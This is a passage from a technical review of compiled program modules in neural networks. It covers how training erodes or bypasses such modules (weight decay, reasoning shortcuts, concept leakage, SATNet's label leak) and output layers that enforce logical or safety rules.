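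The same tendency appears in the odd-or-even task from *ALTA*. The program that works at every length needs only seven rules, but it takes almost as many layers as the string has symbols. A program that counts the ones and looks up the answer needs 31 rules for the training data but only one layer. Networks trained only on answers, without the internal record, failed in the same way as imitations of the counting program, even with 40 layers available. A program that looks short to a programmer is therefore not necessarily simple for a network.

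*Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains when weight decay favours a general method over memorised answers. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces strong predictions with small weights. The weights needed for memorising grow with every additional example, while those needed for a general method stay the same, so memorising is more efficient below some critical amount of training data.

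The theory predicted that a network could lose a general method it already had. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and continued training them on a much smaller set of sums. Their accuracy on other sums collapsed. These networks had learned the general method through training, but the argument depends only on weight size and the amount of data, so a compiled adder left trainable would also be at risk if the fine-tuning data contained only a few sums and training continued long enough.

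### When compiled weights are stable

An exact program can resist small changes if the training data use all of it. *ALTA* proves this for one kind of layer. Its compiler turns each rule into a unit like the "A and B" example above. A rule with N conditions has a weight of 1 for each and an offset of 1 − N, so the unit outputs 1 only if all the conditions hold. The loss is

`L = α · Σ|w| + Σ errors`

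where the first sum runs over all weights and the second over all training examples.

If removing any rule or condition would change some result on the data, and α is below 1, then changing any single weight by a small amount ε raises the loss. The change either adds at least |ε| to the errors while reducing the penalty by at most α|ε|, or it increases the penalty. The compiled weights are therefore a local optimum with respect to changes in one weight at a time.

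The condition on α is stricter in practice because developers usually average the errors over the examples instead of adding them up. If only one of n examples uses a rule, that example contributes only 1/n of the average, so the requirement becomes α < 1/n. With a million examples, α would have to be below one millionth. Training can therefore erode the weights for a rare case even when the data includes that case.

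The proof also assumes that training compares every intermediate result with the program's, and it doesn't cover attention layers or changes to several weights at once. It still gives developers a useful test of whether their data exercise every rule they need. For the addition program in *ALTA*, three-digit sums are enough. The program still adds numbers of any length after one deletes every rule that such sums never use.

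Even where a compiled solution is a local optimum, it may be a narrow one. In the hand-built BERT, a unit adds up three truth values and computes

`10 · [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)]`

where s is the sum. True values arrive as numbers between 0.8 and 1, and false ones as numbers between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible sum for three true values is thus 2.4, and the highest with one false value is 2.2. If training raises both thresholds by 0.1, or about 4%, the unit can output 0 when all three conditions are true. Between the two thresholds its output is very sensitive to s, and outside them it doesn't respond at all.

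In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) tested what happens when training continues from an exact solution. They compiled two algorithms into graph networks: breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. These networks keep a vector for each node and update it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The smallest networks have about 500 weights, and for Bellman-Ford they keep only four numbers per node, including the distance so far and the node's identity.

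The compiled networks were perfectly accurate before training. After further training, accuracy averaged 81% in one set of runs and 82% in the other, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in each. The best runs reached 98% and 100%. Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the training examples, so developers could get an intact module from one run and a badly damaged one from the next.

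Saldyt and Kambhampati partly blame how compiled programs store information. Each number in the vector has a precise meaning, and nothing else in the network can correct an error in it. For example, if 16 nodes are numbered in equal steps from 0 towards 1, an error of just over 0.03 in a node's number can identify a neighbouring node instead. Trained networks spread information over many entries, and plots of the loss were flatter around their weights than around the compiled ones, so the same small change does less harm to a trained network.

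There is little reason to expect continued training to restore the exact program. The researchers also trained the smallest networks from 1,024 random starts. With the design changes that suited the compiled algorithms, the best Bellman-Ford network reached only 89%, although the compiler had shown that perfect weights exist. They also cite Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT as an earlier case of training moving away from a compiled solution, but the 2022 version of that paper reports no such test.

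### Old abilities under a thin change

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning often leaves most of the original computation in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compiled a Tracr program that counts the a's in a string into a network, then trained the network to count the b's. In some versions of the training data, the number of b's always differed from the number of a's by a fixed amount, so the network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding that amount.

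At low learning rates, the network's attention stayed on the a's. The network had kept the compiled counter and changed how it used the resulting count, a thin change that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. The attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was high and the data did not contain the shortcut.

The researchers then trained the network to count a's again. It recovered quickly, even at a very low learning rate, while a network that had first learned to count b's needed a much higher rate and more steps. In a similar experiment with networks that had learned to count by ordinary training, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability.

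They found the same pattern in a language model with 91 million weights that writes children's stories. Fine-tuning it on stories without plot twists cut the share of its stories that had a twist to 44%. Training on twists again for 30 steps brought the share back up to 81%. The same 30 steps took a model that had never been trained on twists from 12% to 31%.

These results can be consistent with the damage to the graph networks because the two experiments measured different things. Saldyt and Kambhampati measured the accuracy of the answers after training, whereas Jain and colleagues tested whether an ability that no longer showed in the answers could be recovered. If training adds a fixed number to a compiled counter's result, the error is easy to repair, but the network violates its specification until someone repairs it.

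The training methods also differed. Saldyt and Kambhampati used Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Jain and colleagues found that compiled networks trained unstably, especially with optimisers of this kind, because so many of their weights are zero. So before training, they added random noise to the weights, too little to reduce accuracy, and they used a simpler optimiser. This setup was more likely to preserve compiled weights than an ordinary fine-tuning run would be.

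Recovery doesn't guarantee that a module is correct. The researchers measured recovery on random strings, so a recovered counter could still be wrong on unusual ones. For a module meant to be exact, the finding is mainly useful for diagnosis. If the module fails after fine-tuning, the cause may be a small change downstream of it, and its core may still be intact.

### Protecting the weights

Freezing the module is the most reliable protection. Developers can confirm that its weights are unchanged by comparing them before and after training.

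Freezing a module takes extra care when it shares matrices with the host. Sah's modules use extra entries of the residual stream, so many of the matrices contain host weights, module weights and blocks of zeros that keep the two apart. Weight decay still shrinks the module's weights when their gradients are set to zero, so developers also have to exclude these weights from the decay, or else copy the original values back after every step. The blocks of zeros also need protection, because if training changes one of them, host activations can leak into the module even when its own weights are intact.

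LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ but adds a correction BA, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. The correction is generally non-zero everywhere, including where W₀ holds the module's weights and the blocks of zeros. LoRA on a shared matrix can therefore erode a module even though W₀ doesn't change. Developers can avoid this by applying LoRA only to matrices that the module doesn't use, or by forcing the correction to be zero wherever the module needs exact values.

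Another remedy is to let the module's weights move but penalise their distance from the compiled values:

`loss + (μ/2) · Σ (w − w_c)²`

where w_c is the compiled value of a weight and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Bunel and colleagues suggested a penalty of this kind as another way to learn from a general program, but didn't test it. It pulls unused weights back to their proper values, which is a real improvement on ordinary decay. But if the training examples push steadily on a weight with gradient g, the weight settles at a distance of |g|/μ from its compiled value. The penalty limits erosion without preventing it.

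Ordinary weight decay also works against the penalty. If both act on an unused weight, it settles at

`w = w_c · μ / (μ + λ)`

When μ equals λ, the weight falls to half its compiled value, and the "and" gate with its threshold at 6 stays off. The gate needs its weights to stay above 75% of their compiled values, so μ must be more than three times λ. Switching off weight decay for the module would be simpler.

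A penalty can still support a proof if the module tolerates small errors. For example, a version of the "and" gate that opens when the sum exceeds 6 works with any two positive weights that are each below 6 and add up to more than 6, which developers could check after training. For a module with thousands of connected units, they would have to prove how far all the weights can move together, and the narrow margins in the hand-built BERT suggest that the weights may hardly be able to move at all.

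Developers can also include examples of the module's task in the fine-tuning data. In Jain and colleagues' experiments with learned abilities, networks forgot the old task more when the new data contained fewer examples of it. The *ALTA* analysis suggests choosing examples that exercise every rule instead of adding more random ones. For an adder, these include sums with long chains of carries. Such examples make damage less likely and easier to detect.

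Finally, developers can recompile the module after fine-tuning and write the exact weights back. This removes all erosion inside the module, but the host may have adapted to the eroded version. Suppose the module's output shrank by half during training and a later layer learned to double it. After recompiling, the doubled signal is twice as large as it should be. The compiler may also need new measurements. Sah's compiler, for example, sets some weights according to how strongly the host's normalisation shrinks its inputs, and fine-tuning can change that.

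Restoring the old weights would discard any improvement that training made to the program. Bunel and colleagues could sometimes read a new program directly from the trained weights, because each line still represented one definite choice. Developers could then prove the new program correct and compile it again. This isn't always possible. One trained program, which adds 1 to every number in a list, gained speed by writing partly to several memory cells at once, and no ordinary program does the same thing as efficiently. It gave its answers with a confidence of only about 0.9.

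If a module is already correct, freezing its weights is the better default because they won't need repair after training. But freezing protects only the module's own computation, and the host network can still learn not to use the module's output.

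## How training bypasses a frozen module

A frozen module still computes what its author compiled, but training can change everything around it. The host network may learn to ignore the module, feed it inputs with the wrong meaning, or use it to carry unrelated information. Any of these can lower the training loss, so ordinary training does little to prevent them. Most measurements of these failures come from small image networks attached to fixed logical rules, where researchers know what the rules' inputs should have been. Language models with grafted modules have the same structure, but researchers have tested them far less.

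### How a noisy module loses its weight

Suppose the output of a system with a frozen module M is

`y = R(h) + g · M(e(h))`

where h stands for the host's activations, e is the trained interface, g is a trained weight, and R is the host's own learned way of finding the answer. At first the interface is untrained, so the module adds the wrong numbers correctly. To the rest of the system, its output looks like noise.

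Say the host's own answers have an error variance (average squared error) of 1 and the module's have 9, with independent errors that average zero. Training can combine them by giving the module a weight of w and the learned path a weight of 1 − w. The combined error variance is

`9w² + (1 − w)²`

Setting the derivative, 18w − 2(1 − w), to zero gives w = 0.1. The combined variance is then 0.9, only slightly better than the host's variance of 1 alone.

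The low weight also slows the interface's learning. The interface's gradient is multiplied by w, so it is a tenth of what it would be if the module supplied the whole answer. The learned path gets nine tenths of its full gradient and improves faster. If the learned path's error variance falls to 0.1 before the interface improves, the best weight for the module drops to 0.1/9.1, or about 0.011, and the interface learns even more slowly. Optimisers such as Adam can partly compensate by rescaling small gradients.

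The outcome depends on which path becomes accurate first. If developers train the interface beforehand and reduce the module's error variance to 0.01 while the learned path's is still 1, the module's best weight is about 0.99. Independent errors are a favourable assumption, though, because both paths read the same activations and a confusing request may cause errors in both. With the original variances of 1 for the learned path and 9 for the module, a correlation of one third between their errors reduces the module's best weight to zero.

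Modules that use step functions, such as rounding, make the problem worse because they block the gradient entirely, leaving the optimiser nothing to rescale. The interface then learns nothing from the answers, while the learned path continues to improve. The system may become highly accurate on inputs like the training data without using the module, but it must then handle longer numbers with the learned path alone.

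### Routers that settle on a few modules

A system with several modules often has a router, a small trained network that decides which module handles each input. Routers tend to select only a few of the modules, or even just one, which the survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) calls module collapse. *Modular Networks* (2018) describes a common explanation, which is that a module the router happens to favour gets more training and improves, so the router sends it still more inputs. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) still treats collapse as the natural outcome of sparse routing unless the training objective counteracts it.

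Collapse can leave useful modules unused. In *Modular Networks*, collapsed models fitted the data worse than models that used more of their modules. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes a chicken-and-egg problem: the router can't learn which module helps until the modules work, and the modules can't learn while the router chooses at random.

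The modules in these studies were trainable. A frozen module can work from the start, but only if its interface does, and further training can improve only the interface. Early in training, the network is therefore likely to come to rely on trainable components instead of the frozen module.

The usual remedies are to choose modules at random for a while or to add a penalty for uneven use. Neither suits an adder well. Even use of eight modules would send 12.5% of all inputs to the adder, whether or not they contain a sum. Training the router on labels that mark which inputs contain sums would be more useful.

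### Right answers from the wrong inputs

A host can also rely on a module completely and still misuse it. Take a frozen module that computes XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the interface has learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Correct answer | Bits the module receives | Module's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
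| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right, so training on answers does not correct the error in the interface. The error appears only when developers reuse the interface. If they connect it to a module for AND, the system answers 0 for "1 and 1" and 1 for "0 and 0".

In neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, this is called a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define it as a way of reading the inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true meanings. Let g be the true values, α(g) the values that the interface passes on, and β the module's function. A reading fits the data if

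`β(α(g)) = β(g)` for every g in the training data

The correct reading of the inputs always makes the module's outputs match the training labels, and any other reading that does so is a shortcut. More data helps only if some new example contradicts the shortcut. No example can do this when the network inverts both inputs to XOR, because the output stays the same. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that a shortcut is an optimum of the training objective, so standard gradient training has no way to leave it.

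For addition, the training examples matter more. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Also training on 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out, because the first new sum fixes the value of 5 and the values of the other digits then follow.

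If the training data contain every pair of numbers and the interface reads each number separately, an ordinary adder has no shortcuts. Two non-negative numbers add up to 0 only if both are 0, so the interface must read 0 as 0. It must then read every other number correctly too, because adding 0 to a number returns that number.

This argument fails for an adder that wraps around at 128, as fixed-width computer arithmetic does. An interface could always read the first number as 10 too high and the second as 10 too low, and every sum would still be right. Even if the same component reads both numbers, it could add 64 to each, because the extra 128 wraps around to 0. Developers should therefore look for such symmetries in a module's function before training an interface for it.

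*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a program that counts the readings that fit a set of examples. With all possible examples, it finds 24 for the XOR of three bits and six for AND. The 24 are the six orderings of the bits combined with the four ways of inverting none or two of them, so they seem to include the correct reading. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and gives a method for checking whether a set of rules leaves only the intended reading. A compiled module suits this kind of analysis because its function is known exactly.

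The analysis assumes that nothing changes the module's result afterwards, but later layers in a language model may also be trainable. The interface could then double both numbers and a later layer could halve the sum, so that 3 + 4 becomes 6 + 8 = 14 and then 7. If the module accepts at most six digits, this system fails on 600,000 + 1, because doubling 600,000 gives 1,200,000, which has seven digits. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied systems that learn the rules as well as the readings. They found that even several remedies together often failed to secure the intended meanings.

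### How often networks take shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested how often networks learn shortcuts in practice. They trained networks on the XOR of three bits and on sums of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They used three methods of attaching logic to a network and collected 30 nearly optimal models for each. All the XOR models had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the addition models, depending on the method.

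When the networks had to process each bit or digit separately, none of them took a shortcut. Separate processing rules out many wrong readings, such as swapping the two digits of a sum, but it isn't enough for every module. A reader that inverts all its inputs changes the XOR of three bits, so training corrects it, but it leaves the XOR of two bits unchanged, so training has no error to correct.

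Separate processing also fails when the training data are too narrow. In another test, the researchers trained the networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections. The answers scored between 85 and 99, but the digit readings scored below 1.

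The same gap appears with real images, in a task that involves deciding from photographs of roads whether a car may move forward, stop or turn. The decisions follow rules about 21 facts, such as whether there is a red light or a pedestrian. Decisions scored 71.4, while identification of the 21 facts scored 39.4. A pedestrian and a red light both require the car to stop, so a network can confuse them and still make the right decision.

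The confusion becomes dangerous if the rules change. The 2024 benchmark suite includes computer-generated road scenes and a new rule that lets emergency vehicles pass red lights. Under this rule, the decision scores of two systems with built-in logic fell from 80 to 62 and from 82 to 72. The score of a network without built-in logic fell further, from 93 to 47, so the fixed rules were still useful. A model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, scored highest, at 81, although its readings were poor too.

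### SATNet and the leaked labels

SATNet, a neural network layer from 2019, shows how easily researchers can overlook a failed interface. Unlike a compiled module, it learns its logical rules from examples. Its developers reported that it could solve 63.2% of test Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the digits, with an image network reading the 81 cells and SATNet filling in the blanks. The image network had apparently been trained without labels identifying the digit in each picture.

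Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that SATNet's training code leaked labels to the image network. The loss covered the digits already printed in the puzzle as well as the blanks. SATNet copies the printed digits to its output, so comparing them with the correct solution gave the image network a label for each picture. After Chang and colleagues removed this leak, the system solved no puzzles, even from the training set. The same correction made no difference when the puzzles came as symbols instead of pictures, and SATNet solved 97.6% of them.

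Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten runs failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the system began to solve puzzles only after the image network had learned to recognise digits. This fits the calculation about noisy modules, in which a logic layer can't contribute much until its inputs are mostly right. The failed runs also show that making every part differentiable isn't enough. On a much easier test, which only required matching a digit to an output, some settings did no better than guessing, while carefully chosen ones reached 99%.

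Later work solved the problem in two ways. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) first trained the image network without labels, and SATNet then reached full accuracy with no leak. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) instead used a general trained network without a separate logic layer, and solved 93.5% of the boards in SATNet's picture dataset. A sufficiently capable learned path can therefore solve such a task by itself, and a host with such a path has little need to learn to use a module.

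### Values that carry extra information

An interface can also identify its inputs correctly and still pass on more than it should. The best evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of human-readable properties and then use only those properties to give an answer. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a network that classifies animals by properties such as "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these properties can't distinguish them, but the network can give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for cats and do the opposite for dogs. The part that gives the answer learns to use this difference, an effect called leakage.

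*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

`I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)`

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no properties and ĉ their predicted probabilities. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. If cats and dogs are equally common, the properties alone leave one bit of uncertainty. If the probabilities reveal the animal, no uncertainty remains, so the leakage is one bit.

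Leakage can happen even if the network learns the properties without being trained on the final answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. The correct report was always "no", so it could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network that saw only the first network's two probabilities told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities reflected how closely a digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which gives some information about which digit it is.

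A differentiable adder can leak in the same way. Suppose a user asks for 3 + 4, and the interface gives the 4 a probability of 0.99 if the request is in French and 0.98 if it is in English, with the remaining probability on 9. The adder then gives 7 a probability of 0.99 or 0.98. The most likely answer is right in both cases, but later layers can detect the language from the difference. If developers then replace the adder with an exact calculator that accepts only whole numbers, as Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest, those layers lose information they had learned to use.

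Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Havasi and colleagues point out that setting "fur" to exactly 1 when an animal has fur can make the final answer worse, because it erases the extra information encoded in that value. Correcting a module's input could likewise worsen the host network's output if the host also uses that input for something else.

Recent designs differ widely in how much they leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that models that represent each property as a vector tend to leak more than those that use a single number. This is a concern for language models, whose activations are long vectors. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the properties as one of its tests for leakage. Any accuracy above the level of guessing after the shuffle indicates leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while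 an earlier model that learns its properties without labels leaked strongly.

### Labels for the module's inputs

The most direct way to correct wrong meanings is to train the interface on labels for its readings. On the road photographs, labels for the 21 facts raised the reading score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the decision score from 71.4 to 68.2, since the network could no longer use whichever readings gave the best decisions.

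A few labels may be enough if the training method uses them well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn each labelled image into a vector and use the average vector for each digit as a prototype. The network classifies images by their distance from the prototypes, so its reading of an unlabelled image has to fit both the rules and the labelled examples. The table shows F1 scores for the readings of DeepProbLog, a system that applies logical rules to a network's predictions. The first two tasks had one labelled example per property (plus altered copies for the reader trained first), and the third had 126 labelled images.

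| Task | Answers only | Reader trained first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of handwritten digits, all even or all odd | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Patterns of shapes and colours | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Real road photographs | 8 | 5 | 16 |

The method works well when examples of the same thing look alike and less well on photographs of busy roads. It also needs a labelled example of nearly every property. On the shapes task, the score fell from 94 to 65 when one property had no labelled examples, and to 42 when two had none.

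Labels for arithmetic take almost no effort to produce, because a program can generate them along with the requests, as one did for Lee's selector. Labeling free-form text takes much more work, because people may have to decide what each request means.

A second task can sometimes replace labels. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained networks on a few pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's readings of the digits scored 0 when it learned only sums, 37.6 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both. This approach requires a second set of correct answers, and the second task must rule out the wrong readings that the first allows. Asking whether the first digit is larger, for example, doesn't rule out all of them.

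### Training the interface first

Training the interface before the rest of the system addresses disuse, because the module is then useful from the start. It can also help with meanings, but the table shows that this effect ranges from large to none. One reason is that a reader trained on a few examples can drift once training on answers begins. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests, ordinary readers became unstable as unlabelled data increased.

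Freezing the reader prevents this drift but lowers the decision score. On the road photographs, a reader trained on full labels and then frozen scored 60.3 on the facts. The system using it scored 64.8 on decisions, 6.6 points below the 71.4 scored by the system trained on answers alone.

Training the reader first and then freezing it does not stop leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues obtained their 69% with a reader frozen in this way. The second network learned to use information that was already in the probabilities.

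### Discrete values

Leakage through probabilities stops if the interface passes on only definite values, such as the digit 4 instead of a 99% chance of a 4, but the system then loses whatever the extra information contributed. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the answer depended on three yes-or-no properties, but the model had slots for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one.) When the model passed on probabilities instead, it reached 0.999 because information about the third property leaked through.

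Discrete values block the gradient, so developers have to estimate it. Havasi and colleagues do this by drawing random values and reinforcing those that lead to good answers. Discrete values can also leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no properties revealed a surprising amount about an image.

Making values discrete doesn't give them the right meaning either. The interface that inverts both bits for the XOR module still passes it exact zeros and ones.

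### Closing other routes to the answer

The host can't bypass a module that is its only way to produce an answer. In the calculation with variances of 1 and 9, removing the learned path raises the initial error variance from 0.9 to 9, but the interface then receives its full gradient instead of a tenth of it.

The 2023 experiments with even and odd digits give a rough measure of the benefit of forcing answers through the rules. All the systems had the same three aids: some labels, a penalty for using too few digits, and a requirement to reconstruct the images. DeepProbLog, which can answer only through its rules, scored 96.2 for readings and 95.4 for answers. A system with a separate trained layer for its answers scored 47.2 for readings and 99.5 for answers. The researchers suspect that the extra layer explains the poor readings, but the systems also differ in other ways. Andolfi and Giunchiglia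 later used prototypes to raise the second type of system's reading score to 98, so a separate answer layer doesn't always ruin the readings.

In a transformer, it is difficult to close every route around a module because the residual stream carries information past it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for information to influence the answer. Developers could shut off the host's own contribution whenever the gate opens, or place the module last so that no later layer can override its output. The host then can't correct the answer when the interface decodes the request incorrectly.

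As a compromise, Havasi and colleagues add a separate side channel for information that the named properties lack, and let users switch it off. They also calculate what share of the useful information the properties contain. A share of 1 means the side channel is unnecessary, and a low share means important properties are missing. An adder's two input numbers determine the sum, so a system that still needs a side channel for sums probably has a faulty interface.

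### Why some learned connections succeed

Saldyt and Kambhampati's host networks learned to use a calculator perfectly from answers alone. Addition is a favourable case for this kind of training. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a theorem for systems that read every input with the same component. If a module gives a different answer for each pair of identical inputs, as an adder does with 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on, then a system that answers accurately must also read its inputs accurately. XOR doesn't meet this condition because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

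The theorem gives limited assurance. For two inputs, the share of misreadings is at most a constant times the square root of the share of wrong answers. If 1% of answers are wrong, the limit on misreadings is 10% times that constant. The theorem also requires that the rules be fixed and each input be read separately, whereas a language model mixes information from all its tokens.

Pretraining probably helps too. A language model has usually learned to distinguish 3 from 4 before anyone attaches an adder, so the interface doesn't have to learn the digits from sums. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues expect pretraining to work somewhat like labels or additional tasks, but they caution that large pretrained models still misidentify some basic visual concepts. It is still unclear whether such models take reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

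## Modules at the output that enforce a specification

Developers can put a module after the host's last trained layer that enforces a compiled rule by correcting or blocking any output that breaks it. The host can't bypass this module, because every output passes through it. The rule holds whatever the host's weights are, so it survives fine-tuning. But it can only cover the output and inputs that are already numbers or symbols, because the module has access to nothing else.

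### Reordering scores

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer to networks that choose among options by scoring them. The main test is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks receive five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) and both speeds, and score five pieces of advice, including "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary.

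One safety rule requires that "clear of conflict" never get the lowest score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The whole order matters because the system combines scores over several possible positions of the aircraft. In this example from the paper, the network breaks the rule and the layer corrects it:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
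| Network's scores | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 |
| Corrected scores | 300 | 900 | 140 | 100 | 500 |

The layer first checks which rules apply to the input. It then looks for a set of comparisons that satisfies them, here "clear of conflict above weak right", and draws an arrow from the higher option to the lower one for each comparison. If the arrows form a loop, no order can satisfy every comparison, and the layer tries another set. Otherwise it puts the options in an order that fits the arrows and assigns the existing scores in that order. If every set fails, it gives no answer.

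Leino and colleagues prove that the layer's output obeys the rules whenever the rules are compatible, and that the network's top choice stays the same if any ordering the rules permit puts it first. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 broke at least one rule. With the layer, all 45 comply, and their top choices didn't change on any of the 5,000 test points for each network. The "correct" answers in the test came from the original networks, so this doesn't show that the advice is good. ART, a method that trains networks to obey the rules, also made all 45 comply but changed nearly 6% of the answers.

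A network can satisfy the rules and still give bad advice. Another rule, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" as the top choice when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, but it allows a turn in either direction, including the worse one.

### Compiling a logical rule into a circuit

Labels can also depend on each other. A network that predicts each label separately may report a cat in a picture but no animal. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of such a network with one that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero:

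`p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)`

Here q is the trained probability of a combination of labels y, and c is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of q · c over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again.

Take the rule that cats and dogs are animals, and suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, "dog" 0.1 and "animal" 0.6, all independent. If there is an animal, the other two labels can take any value. If there isn't, both must be absent. So

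`Z = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.672`

The layer raises the probability of "animal" to 0.6/0.672, or 0.89, and lowers that of "cat" to 0.48/0.672, or 0.71. The combination of "cat" without "animal", which had a probability of 0.32, now has a probability of 0.

The compiler produces this kind of short sum for longer rules by turning "and" into multiplication and "or" into addition. The resulting circuit avoids listing every combination of labels, which for 40 labels would mean about a trillion. Running time depends on the circuit's size, and some rules need very large circuits.

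Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on finding shortest paths in a small grid, predicting people's rankings of sushi, and finding the cheapest routes across maps from the video game Warcraft II:

| Task | Valid, ordinary layer | Exactly right, ordinary layer | Valid, compiled rule | Exactly right, compiled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 7.0% | 5.6% | 100% | 37.6% |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7% | 1.0% | 100% | 20.8% |
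| Warcraft routes | 56.9% | 55.0% | 100% | 78.2% |

The rule helps because the network no longer assigns probability to invalid answers. Still, more than 60% of the grid paths were valid but wrong. The wrong Warcraft routes are usually almost as good as the best ones. When the researchers used the same compiled rule only to penalise invalid paths during training, 75.2% of the grid paths were valid.

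### Moving an output into the allowed region

Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *PiShield*, describe software that builds correction layers from a file of logical rules or linear inequalities. One of their examples is a network that generates artificial medical records, in which a patient's highest haemoglobin reading must be no lower than the lowest. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, use a formula that can enforce such a rule. If the rule has the form a · y ≤ b, then

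`corrected y = y − a · max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖²`

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a. Let y be the pair (highest, lowest). The rule is then "lowest − highest ≤ 0", so a is (−1, 1) and b is 0. If the network outputs (13, 15), the correction works as follows:

1. a · y = −13 + 15 = 2, so the output breaks the rule by 2.
2. ‖a‖² = 1 + 1 = 2, so the amount to subtract is (−1, 1) × 2/2 = (−1, 1).
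3. (13, 15) − (−1, 1) = (14, 14).

The result is the nearest pair that obeys the rule, which may not be the true pair. If the network had swapped the two readings, the true pair would be (15, 13), and both corrected values would be wrong.

HardNet extends the formula to several limits at once, and these limits may change with the input. The limits must be compatible, and the quantities they restrict must be independent of each other, so there can't be more of these quantities than outputs. Min and Azizan prove that a network with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits. They also trained a controller to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. It never broke the safety limits, and its average cost was 519, compared with 948 for a conventional safe controller. A network trained with penalties for violations achieved 480 but broke the limits. *Learning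 Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes using the same projection to restrict a learned model of a physical system to stable behaviour.

Rounding can push a projected value slightly outside its limit, whereas Leino and colleagues' layer avoids this problem because it only rearranges existing scores.

Rules that exclude impossible outputs often improve accuracy only a little. On a driving dataset with 243 logical rules, training with a PiShield layer raised average precision from 0.288 to 0.303.

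### Repairing a region of inputs

If developers know where a network goes wrong, they can calculate a repair for that region. Proofs about the repair work because a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are switched on. A linear function on a region with straight edges reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners, so checking the corners proves bounds on the output for every point inside.

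Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, present REASSURE, which adds a small patch network to the original. Their example is

`y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)`

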